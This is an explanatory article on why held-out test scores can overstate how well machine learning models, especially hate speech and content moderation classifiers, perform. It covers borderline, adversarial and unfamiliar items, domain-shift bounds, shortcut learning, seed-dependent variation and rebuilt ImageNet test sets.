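# Stress testing AI models beyond their own test distribution: borderline, adversarial and unfamiliar items, with evidence from content moderation

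## What a held-out test score measures

Stress testing a machine learning model means testing it on items that someone chose because they might expose a weakness. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data instead, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part it has not seen. For years, this in-distribution score was the main evidence that a hate speech classifier worked. Such a score is hard to rely on in content moderation, the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and acting on them, because the posts come from all kinds of people, some of whom want to get past the model.

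In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a language model then often adapted to such tasks, to separate hateful tweets from all others. On held-out tweets it reached an F1 score (a summary measure, defined below) of 91.5 out of 100 by one way of averaging. They then tested it on 3,728 short posts, most of them built from hand-written templates, in 29 functional tests that each check one named ability. The classifier was right on 26.6% of posts that quoted a hateful statement to denounce it and 71.4% of posts with veiled hostility. On reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves without malice, it was right 39.5% of the time.

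HateCheck has no test specifically for dialect. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested the effect of dialect on a different classifier, an open-source filter that screens prompts for image generators. They had a language model rewrite harmless prompts from Standard American English into five other varieties of English. The filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the originals, 32.4% of the same prompts in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English.

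The BERT figures are out of date, but *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) still reported error rates of 77% to 94% on quoted hate for three language models (Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5). In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four current models through HateCheck in September 2026. All four were right about 95% to 97% of the time, with hateful and harmless posts weighted equally, though one still flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quote hate to challenge it. These results are a large improvement on BERT's, but HateCheck's cases have been public for years and the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

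### How developers make a held-out set

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as relying on "one simple trick", splitting the data into a training part and a test part. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the procedure. Researchers divide the labelled items at random, with perhaps two thirds for training and one third for testing, or 90% and 10% if there are plenty. They train the model on the first part, have it predict the labels of the second part once, and count how often it is right.

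Most projects add a third part, the development set, for choosing between versions of a model. Röttger and colleagues split their tweets 80/10/10, tried 18 combinations of training settings, kept the one that did best on the development set, and only then used the test set. If they had picked the winner by its test set score, that score would have been partly luck. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that a model chosen this way can look better than it is, "sometimes substantially".

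The statistical argument behind the procedure rests on one assumption, that the items are IID: independent and identically distributed. Each item comes from the same fixed source, and drawing one tells you nothing about the next. Call the source *P*, an item *X*, its correct label *Y* and the model *f*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity of interest, the model's risk, as

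$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

where ℓ is the cost of a prediction. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate over everything that *P* could ever produce. Nobody can observe that. The average cost over *n* held-out items estimates it without bias, and the uncertainty shrinks as *n* grows: for an error rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With about 2,500 test tweets and 91.5% accuracy, it is roughly half a percentage point.

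So the estimate is precise but limited in scope. D'Amour and colleagues call it a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from *P*. It doesn't cover performance on any particular type of item or on data from other sources.

The team that collected the BERT classifier's tweets searched Twitter for words from a crowd-sourced lexicon of hate speech, took the 33,458 users whose tweets came up, sampled about 25,000 of their tweets, and paid crowd workers to label them. *P* is the distribution produced by this whole process, including the choice of word list and annotators. A random split carries every quirk of the process into both the training and test sets.

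The test items may also not be independent of the training items, because tweets by one user can land on both sides of the split. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites an extreme example, an older dataset in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets, and the figure for the racist tweets was 90%. A classifier could do well on a held-out part of that dataset by learning how one person writes.

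### From counts to scores

Röttger and colleagues published a micro F1 of 91.5 and a macro F1 of 70.8 for the BERT classifier. If both scores average over the two classes, as is usual, readers can use them with the size of the test set and the share of hateful tweets (5.8%) to calculate the underlying counts to within a tweet or two.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 91 | 52 | 143 |
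| Not hateful | 159 | 2,176 | 2,335 |
| Total | 250 | 2,228 | 2,478 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right: (91 + 2,176) / 2,478, or 91.5%. Recall is the share of violating items that it flags, here 91 of 143, or 64%. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the policy, 91 of 250, or 36%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, 159 of 2,335, or 6.8%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

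$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which stays close to the lower of the two. For the hateful class it comes to 0.46. The same calculation for the non-hateful class gives 0.95, and the macro average of the two is 0.708. The micro average pools all decisions first, and in a task with two classes that makes it equal to accuracy.

The 91.5 therefore deserves some suspicion even before any stress test. A program that never flagged anything would be right on 2,335 of the 2,478 tweets, or 94.2%. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, addresses this problem by reporting the accuracy of a hypothetical "always safe" classifier next to that of real ones. Precision needs similar care, because it changes with the prevalence of violations even when the model stays the same. Recall is calculated from only 143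 tweets, so its standard error is about four points, several times that of accuracy.

Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on prevalence, so they allow a fairer comparison between the held-out tweets and HateCheck. The false-positive rate rose from 6.8% on the tweets to 64% on HateCheck, while recall improved from 64% to 75.5%. HateCheck's hand-written hateful posts were easier to detect because they are short and mostly explicit, whereas the crowd-labelled tweets are messier. A held-out score can therefore greatly understate one kind of error and overstate another.

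All these figures also depend on a threshold. Most classifiers output a number for each item, and someone decides how high it must be before the item counts as flagged. Average precision summarises performance over all thresholds. Sort the items from the highest score to the lowest and move the threshold down the list. In the notation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used programming library,

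$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where *P* now stands for precision and *R* for recall at the *n*th threshold. Suppose that of four posts the first and third in the ranking violate the policy. Recall rises to 0.5 at the first post, with a precision of 1, and to 1 at the third, with a precision of 2/3. Average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

A related measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen violating item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Hartmann and colleagues used it in 2024 to audit Perspective, a moderation service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. On a set of long and mostly explicit comments, Perspective had an AUC of 97.2% and missed 20.9% of the hateful items. On a mostly machine-written set of implicit hate, its AUC was lower but still respectable at 82.9%, yet it missed 75.4% of the hateful items. It wrongly flagged only 1.2%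 of the harmless items in that set, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hate but raised more false alarms. The threshold therefore explains some of the misses that look like a failure to understand veiled language.

None of these measures accounts for how serious an error is. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that the usual score weights every item and every mistake equally, so a 99% accuracy score may conceal severe errors in the remaining 1%.

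### Borderline, adversarial and out-of-distribution items

A stress test changes which items a model is scored on. Sometimes the tester only splits an existing test set into slices, such as posts about one group, and scores each slice. In other cases the tester collects items from a new source, or edits an item in a way that should not change the model's verdict and checks whether it does. With any method, the items that cause trouble tend to be borderline, adversarial or out-of-distribution. These terms mean different things, though writers often treat them as near-synonyms for "hard".

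A borderline item lies close to a policy's line, so careful human judges may disagree about it. Such items can be common. Röttger and colleagues trained a second classifier on about 100,000 tweets, each of which five crowd workers had labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Four of the five agreed on only 55.9% of the tweets. Part of that disagreement concerns spam, and the collectors had deliberately oversampled likely abuse, but contested tweets were clearly common in this dataset. A random split puts them in both the training set and the test set.

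An adversarial item is one that somebody wrote or selected because it makes a model fail. It may still be perfectly clear to human readers. HateCheck, for example, is hard for some models but contains almost nothing borderline. On its five tests of altered spelling, which include misspellings people use to avoid detection, the BERT classifier was right between 43.9% and 69.9% of the time. But at least four out of five human annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the cases first drafted, and HateCheck leaves out the rest. It also leaves out humour, because the people interviewed for it did not agree on when a joke is hateful.

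An out-of-distribution item comes from a source, language, style or topic that is rare or absent in the reference data. Such items can still be easy to classify. The BERT classifier was trained only on tweets, yet it was right on 99% of HateCheck's harmless sentences containing swear words, none of which came from Twitter. In the dialect experiment by Kim and colleagues, the filter that often flagged harmless Chicano English treated Indian English almost exactly like Standard American English. It wrongly flagged only 8% of the prompts in Jamaican English, about half the rate for the original prompts.

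An item can be borderline, adversarial and unfamiliar at once, such as a phrase that a hostile community has just coined to get past a filter and whose meaning outsiders still dispute. But the distinction matters when interpreting a result. If judges disagree about an item, a model's "error" on it may be a reasonable minority view. And if a tester kept only the items that a model got wrong, the failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary traffic.

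### What moderation classifiers and guard models decide

A moderation classifier scores a post for one or more categories of violation, and the platform decides what to do with it. Hartmann and colleagues describe how the platform can delete the post, hold it, restrict it by age or country, attach a warning, or stop recommending it. Some platforms send only the cases near the threshold to a human moderator, and Jigsaw advises against leaving the decision entirely to the classifier. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, so a 1% error rate would have meant five million mistakes a day.

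A guard model does similar work for another AI system. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reads a user's prompt before the main model receives it, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the policy category. Other guard models also read the main model's answer. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard judges whether a request is malicious, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. *GLiGuard* (2026) does all this in one pass and also names the strategy behind a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. Guard models must also handle changing policies. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) criticises classifiers with a fixed list of categories because a new rule requires new labels or new training, and *ProGuard* (2025) lets its model invent a category name when nothing on the list fits.

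Moderation systems receive varied text from a source that keeps changing. People quote, joke, swear in delight and reclaim insults, in many languages and dialects. When Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, the most common concern was that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. Users who mean harm also adapt. When a post is blocked, its author learns something about the filter and can try again with different words, so the classifier's decisions help determine its later inputs. A random split of last year's posts cannot reproduce this feedback. For any given model, the open questions are how much its held-out score overstates its performance in use, when it does so, and why.

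## Why a score from one distribution need not carry over

A held-out score is a highly reliable measure of how a model will perform on new items from the same source. When such a score misleads, the cause is usually a change in the items rather than a statistical error. Sometimes only the mix of easy and hard items differs, and sometimes the model has learned a rule that works only on familiar data.

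### The guarantee for a model's own source

Suppose a team fixes its model *f*, draws *n* items independently from the source *P*, and finds that the model gets a share R̂ of them wrong. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far this share is likely to stray from the true error rate:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R} - R_P(f)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

The left side is the probability that the test result is off by *t* or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), which holds at least 95% of the time. With *n* = 10,000, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.0136. A model that gets 3% of 10,000 held-out items wrong therefore has a true error rate between about 1.6% and 4.4%, unless the sample was unusually lucky or unlucky.

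The formula doesn't depend on the model or the source of the data, so it holds for a list of banned words or a neural network with billions of parameters, and for tweets or chest X-rays. Because it is so general, its margin is wider than some cases require. If the true error rate is near 3%, the usual standard-error calculation gives a margin of only a third of a percentage point.

The team must choose its final model before it looks at the test set. If it tries 18 versions and reports the best score, the margin has to cover all 18 at once, which widens it from 1.4 points to 1.8. The items must also be independent. In an extreme case, 500 users wrote the 10,000 posts, 20 each, and the model is either right on all of a user's posts or wrong on all of them. The test then has only 500 independent observations, and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 6.1.

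More data or a cleaner split can fix either problem, but neither remedy helps once the items come from another source, *Q*. We then need the error rate on *Q*, and the old test set has no items from *Q*. Adding a million more items from *P* would only give a more precise estimate of the error rate on *P*.

### How the mix of items changes the score

Divide the items into slices that do not overlap and together cover everything. If slice *k* makes up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the items and the model's error rate on it is *R<sub>k</sub>*, the overall error rate is the weighted sum

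$$R(f) = \sum_k w_k R_k(f)$$

A hypothetical moderation model is wrong on 1% of clear items, 20% of borderline items and 30% of items with unusual wording. The table shows its overall error on two mixes of these items.

| Slice | Error rate | Share in test set | Adds to error | Share in use | Adds to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 90% | 0.9 points | 60% | 0.6 points |
| Borderline | 20% | 8% | 1.6 points | 25% | 5.0 points |
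| Unusual | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points | 15% | 4.5 points |
| All items | | 100% | **3.1%** | 100% | **10.1%** |

The model's error rate has more than tripled, even though it handles each kind of item exactly as well as before. A test set of 10,000 items would have measured the 3.1% to within 1.4 points, but the error rate in use is 7 points higher.

If the items become easier instead, the held-out score understates how well the model performs. With shares of 97%, 2% and 1%, the same model would have an error rate of about 1.7%. This can easily happen in moderation research, because teams that search for abusive words or oversample likely abuse may end up with a harder mix than a platform's ordinary traffic. If the three error rates stay fixed, the overall error rate can be anywhere from 1% to 30%, depending on the mix of items.

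Hateful and harmless posts are slices too, so accuracy depends on the proportion of each. Röttger and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that misclassified 8.5% of the tweets in its held-out test set, where few tweets were hateful. It would misclassify 21.6% of a queue of user-reported posts if half of them were hateful and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

Real shifts also tend to change the error rates within slices. Write *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* for the shares of slice *k* in the old and new source. The change in overall error then splits exactly into two parts:

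$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,R_k^P + \sum_k q_k\,(R_k^Q - R_k^P)$$

The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of the model doing better or worse on items of the same kind. Suppose users in the example also invent new expressions, so that the error rate on unusual items rises from 30% to 50%. The overall error is then 13.1%, with 7 of the extra 10 points due to the mix and 3 due to the new expressions. A developer who knows the new shares can correct for the mix by reweighting the old results, but detecting the other 3 points requires labeled items from the new source.

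### Rare slices

Reweighting only works if the test set contains enough items from each slice, and for rare slices it usually doesn't. If a dialect accounts for 1% of posts, a random test set of 1,000 will contain about 10 posts in it, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. A slice ten times rarer is missing from 37% of such test sets.

Suppose the model gets all 10 dialect posts right. If its true error rate on the dialect is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* reaches 26%, so a model that fails on about one post in four could still get all 10 right. A hundred posts without a failure would lower the 26% limit to 3%, but a random sample needs about 10,000 items to contain that many dialect posts. A small sample can also make the error rate look too high. Two failures in 10 give an observed error rate of 20%, but the 95% interval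 runs from about 3% to 56%.

The overall score would not reveal a failure on the dialect either. If the model went from getting every dialect post right to getting every one wrong, its overall error would rise by one point, which is less than Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 items. To measure how the model does on the dialect, a developer has to collect dialect posts deliberately.

### A bound on the error in a new source

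Collecting and labelling such items is expensive, so it would be convenient to have a guarantee that extends from one source to another. The best-known attempt comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that a developer trains on the mail of current users and then gives to a new user, who receives a different mix of mail. Their result, leaving out a term for sampling error, is

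$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

Here *H* is the class of models from which the developer chooses, such as all linear classifiers over a given vocabulary. The first term on the right is the error rate on the familiar source, which a held-out test measures well. The second is half of a divergence, a measure of how different the two sources look to models in *H*:

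$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\Pr\nolimits_P[h(X)\neq h'(X)] - \Pr\nolimits_Q[h(X)\neq h'(X)]\big|$$

Two models from the class may disagree with each other more often on items from one distribution than on items from the other. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the disagreement rates on *P* and *Q* for any pair of models, and it can be computed without labels. The last term, λ, depends on labels because it is the smallest sum of errors on *P* and *Q* that any single model in the class can achieve.

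To prove the bound, let *f*\* be the model that achieves λ. The model *f* can be wrong on *Q* only where *f*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on *Q* exceeds their rate on *P* by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on *P* only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

Anyone can gather unlabelled posts from a new platform and roughly estimate the divergence by training a classifier to guess which source each post came from. If no classifier in *H* beats chance, the test finds no difference. But if one is wrong on only 20% of the posts from each source, half the divergence is at least 0.6. For the BERT classifier with its 8.5% held-out error, the bound would permit an error rate of more than 68% on the new platform, which is worse than tossing a coin. Tweets and newspaper comments are surely that easy to tell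 apart, if only by their length and hashtags, and most of those differences have nothing to do with hate.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds a further penalty. With *m* unlabelled items from each source, Ben-David and colleagues add

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where δ is the accepted risk of error and *v* is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of items that its models can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier over 1,000 words, *v* is about 1,000. With 100,000 posts from each source and δ = 0.05, the penalty alone is nearly 2, though no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 60 million posts from each source, and that for a far simpler model than any current guard model.

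λ is harder still. Imagine two platforms with exactly the same posts but different rules, so that 20% of posts are violations on one and acceptable on the other. The divergence is zero, a model can be perfect on the first platform, and it will be wrong on 20% of posts on the second. The entire error sits in λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a published counterexample with the same lesson: close sources and a low error on the first do not guarantee a low error on the second. Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new source, and *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes that researchers therefore assume it to be low. A developer who did have those labels could measure the model's error on them directly and would not need the bound.

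Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, call bounds of this kind "probably vacuous in practice". They examined a method meant to shrink the second term, the divergence, by rescaling an image classifier's internal values until the new images statistically resemble the old ones. It raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9% on artificially corrupted photographs but cut it from 22.6% to 11.8% on small images with a black border. Matching two sources overall does not ensure that each class in one matches the same class in the other. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that methods that alter the data in this way also change λ, so reducing the divergence may not reduce the total.

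The bound is still useful as a list of what a claim of transfer has to assume. Saying that a classifier tested on one platform will work on another assumes that one rule can classify posts well on both, and that the posts are similar in the features the model uses or the differences don't matter. The bound only sets an upper limit on error, so a model may still do very well on a distant source, as the BERT classifier did on HateCheck's harmless swearing.

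### Shortcuts

Whether a model performs well on new items depends largely on which features of its training items it learned to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They demonstrate one with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

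At least three rules solve the original task. A model could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A random split preserves all three patterns, so a held-out test cannot show which rule a model has learned. The test does catch overfitting, where a model has learned peculiarities of the training items that don't recur in other items from the same source, but a model that relies on a shortcut still scores well because the shortcut's pattern also holds in the held-out items.

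"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" collects cases from many fields. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass miss them on a beach. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. In a dataset of arguments, BERT could beat chance at picking the correct line of reasoning by using the word "not" as a cue. The paper also cites a similar case in animals, from a researcher's personal communication, in which rats seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

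Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish ways in which an irrelevant feature can change between training and use. Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs, whatever the background. The training photographs may cover only some backgrounds, so the model later meets new ones. Or they may cover all backgrounds but show the cats indoors and the dogs outside, so the background predicts the answer in training but misleads the model when a dog is photographed indoors. The second situation is more dangerous because relying on the background improves the model's accuracy in training. In an experiment with faces, where hair colour was the irrelevant feature, six classifiers lost on average a tenth of their accuracy in the first situation and 71% in the second.

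Slurs in hate speech data can be a misleading cue, like the background in an image. The BERT classifier was trained on tweets found by searching for words in a hate lexicon, and in such a collection certain words may be good evidence of hate. Quotation and reclaimed use reverse that connection, and the classifier did worst on those cases in HateCheck. But it handled harmless swearing well, so it was not simply detecting rude words. A failed stress test can show that a model has not learned the intended rule without showing which rule it learned instead.

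Hu and colleagues assume that the relevant features keep their meaning, as a cat's coat does. That assumption is unreliable in content moderation, where a harmless phrase can become an insult within weeks and a platform can rewrite its policy overnight. The model then fails even if it had learned exactly the rule its developers intended.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to how easy they are to learn. Once a simple feature predicts the label, the usual training objective gives a network little pressure to learn others, and common training methods favour simple functions anyway. Collecting more data in the same way seldom helps, because the new data contain the same misleading pattern. They recommend testing on data that differ clearly from the training distribution and have well-defined right answers. Most current models struggle on such tests.

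### Models that differ only in their random seed

Sometimes the training data practically force a model to take a shortcut. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a classifier trained on photographs of lesions learned to rely on the ink. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show. If so, a model that ignored the ink would have a worse held-out score, and every well-trained model should share the flaw of relying on it.

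D'Amour and colleagues argued in 2020 that many failures have a different cause. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. These models can differ in how well they work on other data, but their held-out scores give no reason to prefer one to another. Which one the developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that determines things like a network's initial weights.

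They introduce the idea with a simulated epidemic. At first, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is the number of days an infection lasts. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.25 with a *D* of 20. In their simulation, pairs of values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

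A second introductory example uses real data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from age, sex, body mass index and 129 genetic variants. Many variants are nearly interchangeable because people tend to inherit them together, so each model used a different selection. All 1,000 models did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their results varied far more on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between results on the two groups was only 0.135. The standard way of selecting variants did slightly better than random selection on the British group and no better on the non-British group.

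In their fixed procedure for neural networks, the researchers trained the same network many times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly identical. They then ran stress tests and looked at how much the results varied, whether the held-out score predicted them, and whether the differences between models were systematic or noise.

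They used three types of stress test. Stratified evaluations score a model separately on slices of the data, such as patients with different skin types. Shifted evaluations test it on a different distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from a new camera. Contrastive evaluations compare its results on versions of a single item, such as a sentence about "a man" and the same sentence about "a woman".

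The image experiments show the pattern most clearly. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet. They also took a larger model called BiT, already trained on a much bigger collection, and adapted 30 copies of it to ImageNet. The stress tests used artificially degraded versions of the ImageNet test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

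| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on the ordinary held-out test. Two copies with the same held-out score could easily differ by five points on the pixelated images, and the held-out score did little to predict which copy would do better on degraded images. All 50 copies did badly on ObjectNet, with similar overall accuracy, so most of that drop must have a cause they share rather than come from the seed. The copies still often made different mistakes on ObjectNet. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different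 answers on 51% of its images, compared with 16% of ordinary ImageNet images.

For language, the researchers trained BERT from scratch with five seeds and then adapted each version 20 times to several tasks. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test set. The researchers then ran 12 stress tests, including misspellings, irrelevant added phrases, and sentence pairs that share most of their words even though one does not follow from the other. The models' scores varied much more on most of these tests. The rank correlation between the standard score and the stress test score ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 and was close to zero for most tests. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated with each other, so a model that does well on misspellings may still fail on negation.

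Another task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models were right 96.0% to 96.5% of the time on held-out text. The researchers also measured how closely each model's choices followed the real share of women in an occupation, including in sentences where the grammar determined the answer. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model.

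The medical results are more mixed. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain this (*p* = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to vary more within individual skin types than overall, but the evidence was modest for one of the four types examined (*p* = 0.03), and the variation in the other three was consistent with sampling noise. One of those three had only 109 images, another example of the problem with rare slices.

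A model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records shows how such differences can affect individual cases. The researchers compared two copies that differed only in their random seed, shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. When early-morning records appeared to come from the afternoon, one copy withdrew 1,400 warnings and the other 1,206, but only 423 of these warnings were common to both. A version trained without the recorded time did just as well on the held-out data, though it could still partly infer the time from other entries.

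That last result supports the researchers' more hopeful claim that when many models are equally good on held-out data, a developer can add a requirement, such as ignoring the time of day, without losing accuracy. Averaging the models' predictions is a less reliable fix. On pixelated images, the average of all 50 ResNet-50 copies never beat the best single copy.

These models date from 2020 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The larger BiT model was more accurate on every stress test in the table, yet under low contrast its copies still varied about 20 times as much as on held-out images. None of the experiments included a moderation classifier. But the cause D'Amour and colleagues identify, a held-out test that cannot distinguish between candidate models, can arise whenever a team trains or adapts a model. They conclude that a stress test result applies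 to one trained model, not to its architecture or training method. A team that retrains its hate speech classifier every month would therefore have to repeat its stress tests after each retraining, even if the data, the code and the held-out score have barely changed.

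## Comparing scores on old and new test sets

The most direct way to check whether a held-out score carries over is to test the same model on a second set of items. In the best-known studies, which concern image recognition, accuracy fell on the new set, but the models that scored higher on the old set mostly scored higher on the new one too. Results for classifiers of toxic or unsafe text are less consistent.

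### Two rebuilt image test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, by repeating the steps that had produced the originals as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select those that showed the right object. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the same larger collection as its creators, and two of the researchers did the labelling, which paid students had done the first time. The new ImageNet set contained 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 set contained 2,000.

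Every model was less accurate on the new images. The table gives a few of the results.

| Model | Dataset | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| Best model | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
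| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet images amounts to about five years of progress. The best model of 2018 had the right label among its first five guesses for 90% of the new images, while the best entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition had done so for 89% of images from the original collection.

Recht and colleagues split such a change into three parts. With *P* for the old source, *Q* for the new one, and a hat for an error rate measured on a test set,

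$$\hat{R}_Q - \hat{R}_P = (R_P - \hat{R}_P) + (R_Q - R_P) + (\hat{R}_Q - R_Q)$$

The last part is random variation in which images end up in the new sample. With 10,000 images, it is unlikely to exceed one percentage point, far less than the observed 11. The first part arises if researchers have tuned their models to the old test set, so that the models score higher on it than they would on new images from the same source. This was a serious concern because researchers had been competing on both test sets for almost ten years.

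The newest models lost the least accuracy, although tuning of that kind should have hurt them most, because more rounds of it went into them. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Reuse of the old test sets may still have inflated all scores by a similar amount, which this comparison could not detect. But Recht and colleagues think the main cause of the drop is a real difference between the sources.

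Another of their experiments shows how subtle such a difference can be. At least ten workers judged each candidate image for ImageNet, so every image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it. The researchers used this frequency to build three test sets from the same pool, each with a different selection rule.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
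|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed wrong labels from all three sets by hand, but average accuracy still varied by 14 points. This is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few similar models. Selection frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the first set's average frequency was slightly above the original images' 0.71, so by that measure the set should have been a little easier.

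Moderation teams face a similar choice when they decide how many annotators must agree before a post enters the test set. Two teams could sample the same platform, label every post correctly and still report very different scores because one kept only posts on which all annotators agreed.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how general this pattern is. They used more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on a second set. On both axes they used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy *a* into Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*a*), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *a*. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. For many pairs of test sets, the models lay close to a straight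 line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + v$$

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet set and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new cameras, at 88.1% for models that were first trained on ImageNet and 53.6% for models trained from scratch. In several of these comparisons, changing the training settings, the length of training or the amount of data from the old source moved a model along the line but not off it.

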